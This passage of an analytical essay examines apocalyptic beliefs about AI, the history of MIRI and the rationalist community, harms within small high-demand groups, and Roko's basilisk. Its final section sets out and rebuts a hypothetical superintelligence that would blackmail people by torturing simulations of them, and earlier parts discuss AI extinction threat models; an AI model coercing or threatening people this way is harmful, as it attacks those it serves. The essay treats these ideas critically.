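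She found four things in both: a charismatic leader, a belief system that promised total transformation, formal rules, and social pressure from other members. The beliefs gave members a reason to accept the rules. Obeying the rules kept them among people who shared the beliefs, and the group treated doubt as the doubter's own failing. Members still made choices that made sense given their beliefs, but leaving had come to mean betraying everything they valued, so it hardly seemed an option.

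On this account, belief and coercion make each other more effective, so it is a mistake to ask which one holds a group together. Lalich's evidence is detailed, but it covers only the two extreme groups she chose, so it can't show how many other groups have had the same four features and done little harm.

### Believing that the end is near

Very few people who believe that the world is about to end join a high-demand group. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39 per cent of American adults, equivalent to about 100 million people, said that humanity was "living in the end times". People who said this were somewhat less likely than other Americans to consider climate change a very serious problem.

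Support for extreme action seems to depend on what people expect to cause the end of the world. The psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed people in the United States and Canada and found more support for extreme action against global threats among those who thought humans would cause the end. People who expect God to cause it have less reason to try to stop it. Destruction by AI would be caused by humans, since people are building AI and could stop. But it is easy to say in a survey that you support extreme action, and few of those who say so will ever take any.

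The religion scholar Robert Geraci, in a 2008 article and a 2010 book, *Apocalyptic AI*, compared the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec on AI with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both he found people who felt out of place in a corrupt world and expected a perfect one to replace it, and new bodies fit to live there. The anthropologist Beth Singler observed a transhumanist conference and LessWrong, and found anxiety about the present behind both hope and despair about AI. She argued that people expressing either one are passing moral judgement on the world as it is and calling on others to act.

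*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) divides end-of-the-world stories into six stages: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the flaw is the mortal body, the trials include mass unemployment, and the rescuer is the researcher who solves alignment instead of God. Thelot infers from these similarities that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

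A prediction can fit Thelot's pattern and still be true. One of Thelot's examples of a rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. A real asteroid on course for Earth would also fit the pattern, and astronomers would measure its orbit to find out whether it was going to hit. The pattern is also a poor fit for many researchers who worry about AI. Thelot describes believers who consider catastrophe inevitable and necessary for paradise, whereas these researchers think it unlikely and want to prevent it.

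Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. This is better evidence, though only of how readily people make such predictions. It is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a date on personal authority, but a weaker reason to distrust an argument whose steps other people can check. Also, if any of the predictions had been right, no one would have been left to record it.

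The essay's argument about who would benefit from the promised future is stronger. At first, only people who could pay would be able to upload their minds or leave the planet, so a future that its promoters describe as salvation for humanity might save few people. This objection would be fair even if superintelligence were certain to arrive.

### TESCREAL

The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru group several of these beliefs under one name, TESCREAL. The letters stand for:

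- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves
- extropianism, which looks forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds
- singularitarianism, the expectation of superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- cosmism, which is close to extropianism
- rationalism, here meaning the rationalist community
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

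Torres considers the bundle a dangerous secular religion and asks what its believers would refuse to do to reach paradise.

Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, agrees that the term "TESCREAL" describes something real. Yudkowsky thinks that building superintelligence with present knowledge would kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. They can disagree about this only because both believe that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else and that minds descended from ours could spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because the peasant would mainly notice that both want to choose their rulers by voting.

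The beliefs these movements share don't predict where they disagree. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one item in the bundle as accepting them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. The label also groups people who want to stop AI with people who want to speed it up.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is "about factual matters", above all how likely AI is to cause extinction. But two people can agree on the odds and still disagree about how much anyone must sacrifice to change them. Brennan also wrote that Torres had found little evidence of people acting on the conclusions of the movements' disturbing thought experiments. However, Brennan's own interviews with members of troubled groups suggest that some people did act on very strange reasoning.

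### Ten people from troubled groups

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (August 2025) draws on Brennan's conversations with ten people connected with groups in or near the rationalist community, and with others who knew its early days. The article doesn't explain how Brennan chose them. Brennan is a rationalist whose interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. These ties led people who often distrust outsiders to speak frankly, but people more critical of the community might have refused to be interviewed by one of its members.

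Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them apparently harmless, in a community that otherwise functions well. One interviewee suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". Ten interviews can't settle whether that is true, but they are more useful for showing how the trouble developed.

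Most of the interviewees insisted that beliefs were the core of the problem, and that isolation and pressure made it worse. Many academics who study abusive groups think the reverse. Brennan sides with the interviewees. The Zizians are a small group linked to six deaths, and Brennan attributes their violence to an unusual theory of decision-making, but calls any account of life inside the group speculative because it has no former members to ask. Former members of other groups can say what they believed, but they have more trouble telling how much they would have believed in different company. They may also prefer to remember being convinced rather than controlled.

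The interviews suggest how the belief about AI can lead someone into such a group. She becomes convinced that humanity will probably die out unless somebody does something heroic. She can't do AI research, perhaps because she lacks the skills or is too depressed to work. Other careers now seem pointless, so she attaches herself to any project that might help, or to anyone who offers to repair her mind so that she can be of use. Some members of these groups were prosperous and stable, but most had poor mental health, no job or hardly enough money for rent. People with somewhere else to go could push back or leave, and sometimes had good experiences in the same organisations that harmed others.

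Isolation made it hard for members to tell when something was wrong. People check their beliefs against those of the people around them, so a foolish belief can seem like common sense when four friends all share it. A group can become isolated without anyone planning it. At Leverage Research, an organisation that studied psychology, members drifted away from outsiders partly because they shared a house to save money. Rationalists also pride themselves on not deferring to conventional experts. Some then defer to an unconventional expert instead, so neither society nor their own judgment checks their beliefs.

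When Brennan asked what daily life had been like, people from the dysfunctional groups described constantly talking about one another. One remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign that you would selfishly let your comrades down. Groups that wrote for outsiders or built things together did better, because they could tell whether they had succeeded. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clearer thinking, tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help.

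Without such tests, members could believe that everything they did was important. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians said that in a story where every action has great meaning, small things seem very big. Such a story also makes big things seem no bigger than small ones, so a gunfight with the police feels no more extraordinary than an argument about the dishes.

### Black Lotus and Benton House

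Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its leader, Brent Dill, taught a system drawn partly from the role-playing game *Mage: The Ascension*. The system was supposed to free members from social convention and let them take control of their lives. He also taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others. When an outsider was popular or respected, he pointed out or invented ways that person exploited the weak.

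Dill persuaded some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that were true, almost any amount of time, money or emotional effort spent on his recovery would be worth it, and according to Brennan he welcomed sex as well. The argument about superintelligence has the same form. Dill himself was the main authority on how much good he would do, and nobody could check his estimate until he recovered.

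If a follower complained about Dill's behaviour, he asked several others what they thought. Even if three of them told him he was in the wrong, he could send a fourth who agreed with him to talk to the person who had complained. She would then hear from an apparently independent friend that Dill was right.

Brennan calls Dill an alleged rapist, and the article mentions violations of sexual boundaries and pressure to take drugs, but it cites no court finding on these accusations. One interviewee considered Dill's cynicism more harmful than the boundary violations or the drug pressure, because it took a long time to learn to trust people again. Another remembered the group more warmly. He had spent years in a dead-end job when Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He was soon working sixteen-hour days leading a dozen people, and found he was good at it. Brennan thinks Black Lotus would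 have been fine without Dill.

Benton House, the first rationalist group house, was meant to attract talented young people to the cause. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed. He believed in the cause as sincerely as anyone, and when he didn't want to get up in the morning, he told himself that "the lightcone", rationalist slang for the future of the observable universe, depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program.

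Blume learned to program. Residents also learned to drive, found jobs, wrote posts for LessWrong and played games that tested how well they judged their own certainty. One helped somebody immigrate. Blume's mood improved, but he now thinks nobody can live like that forever. Today he works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health.

Brennan concludes that Blume was as vulnerable as many people who came to harm, and that he fared better because of what his community did with his idealism. Kanter's work suggests one reason this mattered. A member who gives a group her savings loses them if she leaves, but one who learns to program can take the skill with her. Every month at Benton House made it easier for Blume to live somewhere else. But a follower who spent a month trying to cure Dill's depression had achieved nothing unless Dill recovered, and so had a reason to stay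 another month.

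## The Singularity Institute, MIRI and the rationalist community

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. He had already written *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000, revised 2001), which defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". An older definition, by someone else, had covered anyone who advocated the idea that a singularity was coming. Yudkowsky wanted people who acted, and he scored them by how actively they helped. Helping when a chance came along scored 25 per cent, looking for chances scored 50, and planning and creating them scored 80. He acknowledged that many people lacked the time or talent for that, and said that the will to help was what really counted.

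The hoped-for reward was "Apotheosis", which meant endless life and endless growth in mind and character for every human being. Yudkowsky said no one could ever promise this, because superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of people and might break them up for spare atoms. He thought that even then, dying in the creation of something better would be less pointless than dying of old age.

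Yudkowsky's work also gave him an immediate reward, because he felt free of the ordinary guilt of living comfortably in a rich country. About 150,000 people die every day, and he wrote that because he was working to end death and every other evil, there was no starving beggar or abused child he could not look in the eye. He wrote, "All you have to do is try to help save the world." But people who escape guilt this way may find that it returns when they stop working.

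He denied that the principles were articles of faith. People could reject most of them and still be Singularitarians, and neither he nor the institute had any authority over anyone. To show what he meant, he imagined that Alice gives Bob a million dollars for a plan and Bob hires Carol to carry it out. Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because all three are pursuing a goal of their own. Supporters with religious motives were welcome if they kept them out of the engineering, which was to involve pressing buttons and no chanting. (He could joke about this. In 1998 he had announced *Coding a Transhuman AI* with the alternative title "Applied Theology 101".)

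These principles would have been inconvenient for a leader who wanted obedience, because believers were to demand commitment of themselves rather than answer to anyone else. That also left them with nobody to tell them when they had done enough. Yudkowsky wrote that if every other Singularitarian died in a "tragic trucking accident", the last one would carry on alone.

### From haste to fear

Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence built quickly because he feared nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) expected nanotechnology to lead to a war that could kill everyone. He thought a superintelligence might prevent that, so people had to build one first, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He intended to spend his life on this work.

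Yudkowsky had once been sure that a superintelligent machine would also be supremely ethical. He was less sure by the time of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), in which he tried to design a benevolent one. He had acknowledged that his arguments might contain a fundamental mistake, but the risk didn't feel real to him, and he still didn't feel that the project could fail. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), that changed in late 2002, when he saw that his 1997 AI proposals, so far as they made sense at all, would have killed everybody. He concluded that he must not proceed until he knew it was safe. He also refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because he found the thought too flattering.

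This is Yudkowsky's own recollection, written about six years later. Still, his published plans did change, and the change lowered his standing among AI enthusiasts, who respected people with code to show. He stopped claiming that building superintelligence faster was safer, but he still believed that the stakes were as high and that a few people had to act. Supporters now had to help work out how to build a safe superintelligence before anyone else built an unsafe one.

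Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, thought this was risky. In reply to the 2008 essay, he wrote that solving safety would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving safety beforehand was unlikely to be the one who built it.

### What the institute asked for

In its first few years, the institute mostly paid Yudkowsky to think. The grants it made from 2002 to 2004 went to him, according to *SIAI*, a LessWrong member's examination of its tax filings. By 2009 it was recruiting. That summer, fifteen LessWrong readers spent time in a large house in Santa Clara, California, and Anna Salamon, who worked for the institute, then invited others to come at any time of year.

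In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009), Salamon offered room, board and, if necessary, airfare, "but no other stipend". Fellows would write papers on AI risk, improve websites and "consider long term life paths". She wrote that talented people had held back from applying because they doubted they were good enough, and added that "that kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it". This was friendly encouragement for shy people to apply, but it also gave them a small share of the blame for human extinction if they hesitated.

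The replies suggest what drew people in. A Swedish software developer had spent five weeks of his holiday with "the smartest and most dedicated people I have ever met", and had returned to look for a job nearby so that he could donate part of his pay. An 18-year-old high-school dropout asked which skills he should learn to be of use. Salamon told him to learn mathematics or programming, practise making friends and exercise. She also warned that acting on conclusions about remote matters can be dangerous for people who reason badly.

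Salamon gave potential donors estimates of the lives at stake. According to an unsympathetic report in The New Atlantis (2009), she put the risk from AI at 7 per cent and the number of lives it threatened at about 7 billion at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, and recommended funding the institute. In answer to a LessWrong reader with $1,000 to give away, she wrote that she "might very crudely ballpark" the institute's work at eight expected lives saved per dollar, counting only people already alive. Another reader calculated that, at that rate, $150 would save as many people as Oskar Schindler did.

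By Salamon's numbers, a 7 per cent risk to 7 billion people meant an expected loss of 490 million lives. At her figure of eight lives per dollar, about $61 million would remove the whole risk. Philanthropists have since spent several hundred million dollars on AI safety, and hardly anyone in the field thinks the danger has gone. This doesn't refute her, because she was estimating the value of the next donation, and early donations usually do more good than later ones. But it does show how much she assumed a small charity could do. Several LessWrong readers said that an estimate this far above every other charity's was probably wrong. At least one said he would give the institute his money if it was right.

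People asked the charity evaluator GiveWell several times about the value of donating to the institute, and it took up the question in *Singularity Summit* (2010). Pay at the institute was modest. When GiveWell (2011) interviewed the staff, Yudkowsky was earning about $80,000 a year, the institute's president, Michael Vassar, $60,000, and Salamon $36,000. People in the fellows programme got room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month.

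In 2012 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend the institute. His criticism became one of the site's most upvoted posts up to then. Karnofsky later came to believe that AI risk was very important, and Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he went on to lead, gave the institute millions of dollars.

Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's director in 2011, had quit his job and moved to Berkeley within months of first reading about the intelligence explosion. In *High impact interview 1* with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, he said he logged an average of 61 hours of work a week. He wanted to hire "9 young John Conways", a reference to the mathematician, to form a team with Yudkowsky. He thought the team could take "a shot at saving the world once and for all" for as little as $5 million a year.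 He told most other people that they would do more good by earning money elsewhere and donating it.

Muehlhauser also had a "nagging worry" that his work was increasing the risk he meant to reduce. His remedy was to try really hard, "and then try harder", but if his work was increasing the risk, more effort would increase it further.

None of these appeals carried a penalty for refusing. Donors could stop giving without losing anything, and fellows who left lost only their rooms. But anyone who believed the estimates would find the appeals hard to turn down.

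### Heroic responsibility

Yudkowsky named the feeling "heroic responsibility" in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he published free online between 2010 and 2015. Harry, a scientifically minded eleven-year-old, explains to his friend Hermione that it means "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault," even if you have told a teacher.

The idea of heroic responsibility is partly right. A nurse who reports a mistake to a doctor, sees him ignore it and finds another doctor is taking responsibility for the patient rather than just for reporting the mistake. But she can usually succeed. Suppose a researcher's work has one chance in a million of preventing extinction. By ordinary standards, she has done her part if she works well. Under heroic responsibility, she gets credit only if everyone survives, so she will almost certainly fail and be at fault, however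 well she works. If she were judged by expected value, she would get credit for improving the odds, whatever the outcome.

Many readers took the phrase as advice, although it is Harry who says it and not the narrator. Harry's confidence in his own judgement leads him into terrible mistakes, and by the end of the story he is under a magical vow not to destroy the world.

Many of them had arrived by reading the Sequences, several hundred essays Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009, mostly about how people's thinking goes wrong and how to improve it. He held that rationality should produce visible results, and that a person who learned to notice her own biases could do things others thought impossible. The essays offered a bright, lonely reader a method, a group of people who used it and a major problem to apply it to. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, one of the community's most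 popular writers, doubted the method as early as 2009. He found the essays enlightening but saw little sign that they made people more successful.

Salamon and others founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012 to teach the method in workshops. In a follow-up study, CFAR reported that participants were somewhat happier with their lives a year after attending. The study had no comparison group, so some of them might have become happier anyway. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and concentrated on mathematical research into alignment. The two organisations shared an office in Berkeley, and their staff had many friends in common.

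### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor turned down a job at Google in 2015 to work at MIRI for less money. She liked the research and did some of her best work there. People were already calling the place a "cult" because its members held unusual beliefs, including that the future of the world depended on a small set of people, many of them members. This didn't bother her, because she thought the beliefs were reasonable.

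Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, wrote that in early 2017 a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years, and that MIRI's leaders also came to expect it sooner. As this happened, MIRI became secretive and told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, since a person with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. When Taylor wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, colleagues discouraged her, saying that discussing the question openly could bring dangerous AI sooner.

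The arguments Taylor met were hard for someone inside the community to answer. One member told her that if she doubted short timelines, she must think herself a better reasoner than Yudkowsky. Taylor notes that Yudkowsky would reject this way of arguing. She also says Salamon complained that Vassar, who had by then left the institute and become its critic, was causing a colleague to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor thought Salamon was worried that people would no longer agree on who their leader was. Salamon said years later that she had been concerned about bias. If Taylor was right, the community had moved some way from the principle that a Singularitarian has no leaders.

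Much of the pressure was psychological. Friends and colleagues spent hours "debugging" one another, looking for the mental habits that held a person back. Taylor recalled that people with more standing usually debugged people with less. She once asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, and he said yes. Salamon later said that was only some people's plan. Most of Taylor's friends were in the community, and she drifted away from the ones who weren't.

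She came to feel that it was "uniquely my job to solve the problem" of alignment. In October 2017, after taking psychedelic drugs to try to fix several mental problems at once, she had a psychotic break. She believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and for days she was afraid to move in case she hurt someone. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and months in severe depression. She wrote that at least three other people in the circle closest to MIRI and CFAR had gone into psychiatric hospitals, and that at least one had worked at MIRI for a significant time.

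Taylor kept quiet about all this for four years because she was afraid. At one point she had imagined a MIRI executive assassinating her, though she says she would have bet heavily against it. More realistically, she feared that people would call her crazy and stop listening to her. She doesn't describe any attempt to make her stay, and she didn't regret choosing MIRI over Google.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them but had misunderstood him. She had quoted him as saying that "we" must carry out a plan to save the world involving nanotechnology and a copy of a human mind. Soares said that by "we" he had meant humanity rather than MIRI, and he had never had much confidence in the plan. A pseudonymous commenter on her essay made further charges against CFAR, including that team members kept mostly to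 themselves and looked down on outsiders as "normies". Others who had worked there said this didn't match their experience, and one said his ties to family and outside friends had grown stronger while he was there.

Alexander disputed the cause. He attributed the breakdowns mainly to a circle around Vassar, who he said taught that ordinary society was hopelessly corrupt and encouraged people to free themselves through harrowing conversations and drugs. He admitted he lacked hard evidence for parts of this. After talking to Vassar, who disagreed, Alexander added that they both accepted there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the community, and that Vassar might not have been a central member of it.

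Taylor rejected the explanation in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). She had taken psychedelics before she knew Vassar well, and friends of his who were in touch with him had sent her to hospital. Two other people who had talked with him a lot and become psychotic said he wasn't the main cause. A third said he had been fixated on Vassar but had rarely spoken to him. Taylor thought her job had contributed more. MIRI expected her to think about scenarios in which an AI tortures astronomical numbers of people, and colleagues had told her that a careless blog post could endanger the world. When she became psychotic, she believed she had created hell.

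The link Taylor draws between her job and her delusion is plausible, but people build delusions out of whatever is on their minds, so we can't tell from its content what caused her illness. She had also taken drugs and lost a great deal of sleep. The secrecy is easier to establish, because MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most new research private by default. This made it harder for Taylor to judge the claims that frightened her, since any evidence for them was secret too.

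### How many people

Whether four hospitalisations are a lot depends on the size of the group. A 2019 review by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues pooled studies from several countries and found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people each year. Young adults have higher rates. At an assumed rate of 50, one would expect 4.5 cases among 3,000 people over the three years from 2017 to 2019, but only 0.3 among 200, so four cases in the smaller group would be more than ten times the expected number. Some of the hospitalisations may not have been for psychosis. But Taylor was describing the immediate social circle of two small organisations, which was certainly nearer to 200 people, and Alexander and Vassar both agreed there was a cluster.

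The wider community has no membership list, so the best evidence of its size is its own surveys, which miss people who don't answer and include people who only read the website. LessWrong's survey drew 1,090 responses in 2011 and 3,083 in 2016, when it also went out to related sites. A 2020 survey on Alexander's blog, which has many readers who wouldn't call themselves rationalists, drew about 8,000. A reasonable estimate is a few thousand committed participants around the world and many more occasional readers. Only a minority of them live near Berkeley, and MIRI's staff has never numbered more than a few dozen.

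If the roughly six strange groups that Brennan counted averaged 20 members, which is only a guess, they would include about 120 people, or 4 per cent of a community of 3,000. The share would be much higher among the few who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on saving the world. The lower figure is a fair measure of the risk to someone who reads LessWrong, and the higher one of the risk to someone who organises their life around it.

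### Resisting the attractor

Yudkowsky had warned of this kind of trouble in "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", a 2007 essay in the Sequences. He argued that any group with an unusual goal drifts towards treating outsiders as enemies and its own ideas as beyond criticism. He compared resisting the drift to cooling a house in summer, which works only while the air conditioner is running. He thought that members of a good cause have to work as hard at resisting it as anyone else.

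This is a better defence than denying that the danger exists, and parts of the community did work against the drift. Members welcomed Karnofsky's attack on the institute, and LessWrong still hosts Taylor's essays along with the arguments against them. But knowing about the drift didn't stop it. Members voted Taylor's first essay down from more than 200 points to 61 after Alexander's comment, which had 382 points by the time she replied. In 2010, Yudkowsky himself had banned discussion of a frightening thought experiment on the site.

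A second defence is that Yudkowsky has never been much interested in running people's lives. He wrote some essays in 2009 about how rationalists might organise, but mostly left the organising to others. When a reader of Salamon's appeal complained that an old document by Yudkowsky made the institute sound like a club for geniuses, Yudkowsky answered that it was meant for applicants to the "Final Programming Team of the End of the World", not for everyone who wanted to help. He added that Salamon and Vassar could cooperate with many more kinds of people than he could.

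A writer who asks for little personal loyalty is less dangerous than a leader who demands it, but his distance also had a drawback. His essays persuaded thousands of young people that the world was in danger and that they might have to save it. Some of them moved to Berkeley, where nobody was in charge of what happened to them. Some learned to program at Benton House, and others found people who were glad to tell them what to do.

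### Dying with dignity, and the 2025 book

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the secret research had largely failed. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should aim to help humanity die with a little more dignity. In the post, an imagined reader asks whether this is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky leaves the reader to decide.

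Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. When the chance of survival is small, each doubling earns one point. Raising it from one in a million to two in a million therefore counts for as much as raising it from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, although with 8 billion people alive the first saves 8,000 lives in expectation and the second saves 8 million. Someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless can still do work that counts, without having to persuade herself that it will succeed. Yudkowsky also warned people not to bet everything on an unlikely scheme by reasoning that everyone is doomed otherwise. This standard was gentler for anyone living under heroic responsibility, though it was also very bleak for a nineteen-year-old to read about.

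In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present techniques will end up with goals that nobody intended and will kill everyone in pursuing them. The philosopher William MacAskill, who also considers the risk serious, thought the book relied too heavily on the assumption that AI will leap to superintelligence suddenly, leaving no time to learn from weaker systems.

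*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence. Governments would monitor any collection of more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build, and be prepared to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. The book asks much less of its readers. It asks them to contact their elected representatives, join a lawful protest, and then get on with their lives. Its website also invites people to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others will do the same.

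In 2009, when Salamon put the risk at 7 per cent, the institute was inviting people to reconsider their careers and work for room and board. Its leaders now think that superintelligence built by present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, yet they ask most people to make a phone call and perhaps spend a day in Washington. MIRI still wants donations and staff, but it no longer expects nine brilliant mathematicians to save the world. A treaty depends more on small efforts by millions of people than on any one person giving up everything.

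## Roko's basilisk: a threat to those who do not help

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a benevolent superintelligence, if someone built one, might punish everyone who had known about existential risk but "didn't give 100% of their disposable incomes" to reducing it. Those punished might include people who had turned down appeals like the Singularity Institute's. Readers later named the idea Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because anyone who merely heard the argument would supposedly be in danger.

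According to *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a website hostile to LessWrong, Roko was an intern at the institute at the time. The day before he posted the basilisk, he had written about the strain of giving everything to a cause, including on donors whose partners threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money. The basilisk post proposed a way to relieve that strain.

### What Roko argued

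Yudkowsky hoped for an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Roko tried to work out how such an AI would treat the people who could have helped to create it:

1. People die every day whom the AI could have saved if it had existed sooner.
2. It would have come sooner if the people who understood the problem had given more.
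3. They would have given more if they had expected to suffer for holding back.
4. Some of them could work out in advance how the AI would treat them.
5. So the AI has a reason to be the kind of agent that punishes them, because they will foresee the punishment and give more.

Such a threat can influence only people who foresee it, so the AI would have no reason to punish anyone else. Roko imagined a future of "fun and plenty" for people who had ignored the problem and "a living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to help. The AI could simulate any of them who had died by then. Many people on LessWrong thought that an accurate simulation of you would be you, and so that you should fear its pain as your own.

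Roko thought that even people who gave more out of fear made themselves likelier targets, presumably because they had shown that threats worked on them.

People often retell this as a pitch for donations, but Roko was arguing against building such an AI, as Rob Bensinger points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

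He also offered donors a cheap way to avoid punishment. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. Roko thought that a donor who bought a ticket and firmly resolved to give any winnings to the cause had done what was required of her. When someone asked whether he was doing this himself, he answered "sure".

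### Choices that someone has predicted

By the time the AI exists, people will already have donated or kept their money. The idea that a threat from it could still influence their choice comes from work on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960.

You face two boxes. A clear one holds $1,000. A closed one holds $1 million if a very good predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes. Under causal decision theory, the standard account, you should consider only what your choice can cause. Your choice can't change what is in the closed box, so you should take both, which leaves you $1,000 better off whatever it holds. But if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take both boxes get $11,000 on average, and people who take only the closed one get $990,000.

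Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory to win the million. An agent that follows it thinks of its decision as the result of a calculation. An accurate predictor must have done the same calculation, or one that gives the same answer, so the agent chooses as if it were determining both the prediction and its own action.

The theory also lets an agent cooperate with an exact copy of itself. Suppose each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends cheating, because it pays better whatever the other player does. But two exact copies will always make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each.

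In Roko's scenario, the AI faces the boxes and the donor is the predictor. Punishing her is like leaving the $1,000 behind, because the AI gives something up after she has already made her decision. But if she can predict the AI accurately, she would have feared and helped an AI that punishes. An AI that reasons timelessly might therefore consider the punishment worthwhile.

### Why the threat fails

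If the AI follows causal decision theory, it has nothing to gain from torturing people, because the donations are in the past and torture uses up resources. Yudkowsky called this the most obvious obstacle, but he couldn't rely on it, because his own work challenged causal decision theory.

*Roko's basilisk*, an article on LessWrong's sister site, the Alignment Forum, quotes another objection he made in 2014, which applies even if the AI reasons timelessly. The AI would most like people to fear the punishment without having to carry it out. It has a reason to carry it out only if people could tell beforehand whether it was bluffing. If the AI gains a hundred times as much from a donation as it loses by punishing someone, punishing is worthwhile even if a real threat makes people just one percentage point likelier to donate. But someone reading a blog post in 2010 reads the same words and feels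 the same fear whether or not the threat is real, so a real threat makes her no likelier to donate, and the AI gains nothing by punishing her.

To tell a real threat from a bluff, she would need something like the AI's source code. Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried.

People can also refuse to give in to such threats. If someone always ignores them, threatening that person brings in no money, and an AI that can simulate the person will predict this. Yudkowsky's rule was to accept trades that benefit both sides and ignore blackmail. He later described a milder version of the rule for a game in which two people must agree how to split $10 or get nothing. If one player demands $6 instead of a fair $5, the other agrees slightly less than five times in six. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average,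 so the first player has no reason to make it.

This defence is incomplete. One commenter on Bensinger's post objected that people can't reliably commit themselves to refusing, and that a blackmailer might commit first to ignoring their refusal. Timeless decision theory is unfinished, and nobody has proved that it resists blackmail. The Alignment Forum adds that failing to resist it would be a reason to think the theory wrong. RationalWiki tells frightened readers more simply that decision theories don't bind human beings, so a person who gets a terrible answer from one can stop using it.

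### Pascal's wager and rival AIs

Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists. If God does exist, they gain eternity in heaven, and if not, they lose only the trouble of a pious life. Even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite loss. Critics usually reply that there are many possible gods, and one of them might send people to hell for worshipping a rival or for believing out of self-interest. Each god has some chance of existing and could give an infinite reward or punishment, so the calculation no longer favours any of them.

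The same reply works against the basilisk. Suppose there is a one in a million chance of an AI that tortures people who didn't donate, and the same chance of one that tortures people who did. Giving away all your income then doesn't change your risk of torture. Yudkowsky mentioned the possibility of an opposing AI in the original discussion, and RationalWiki reports that by 2020 Roko himself thought his argument failed for this reason. A commenter on Bensinger's post imagined the rival AIs competing for support. One would promise paradise as well as threatening torture, another would ask for only a cent, and a third would drop the threat, though someone else replied that they could all be lying.

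The basilisk can exist only if somebody builds it, while the existence of Pascal's God doesn't depend on what people do. The people the basilisk threatens are among those best placed to make sure that nobody builds it. The threat is also weaker than the one in Pascal's mugging, which is made by someone who already exists.

The anthropologist Beth Singler examined the comparison with Pascal in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). She treats the episode as an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form among people who may not think of themselves as religious. Part of her case is that people expected the singularity to be a being with a will of its own. In an interview quoted in Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence*, she said it was interesting that an "explicitly secular community is adopting religious categories, narratives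 and tropes".

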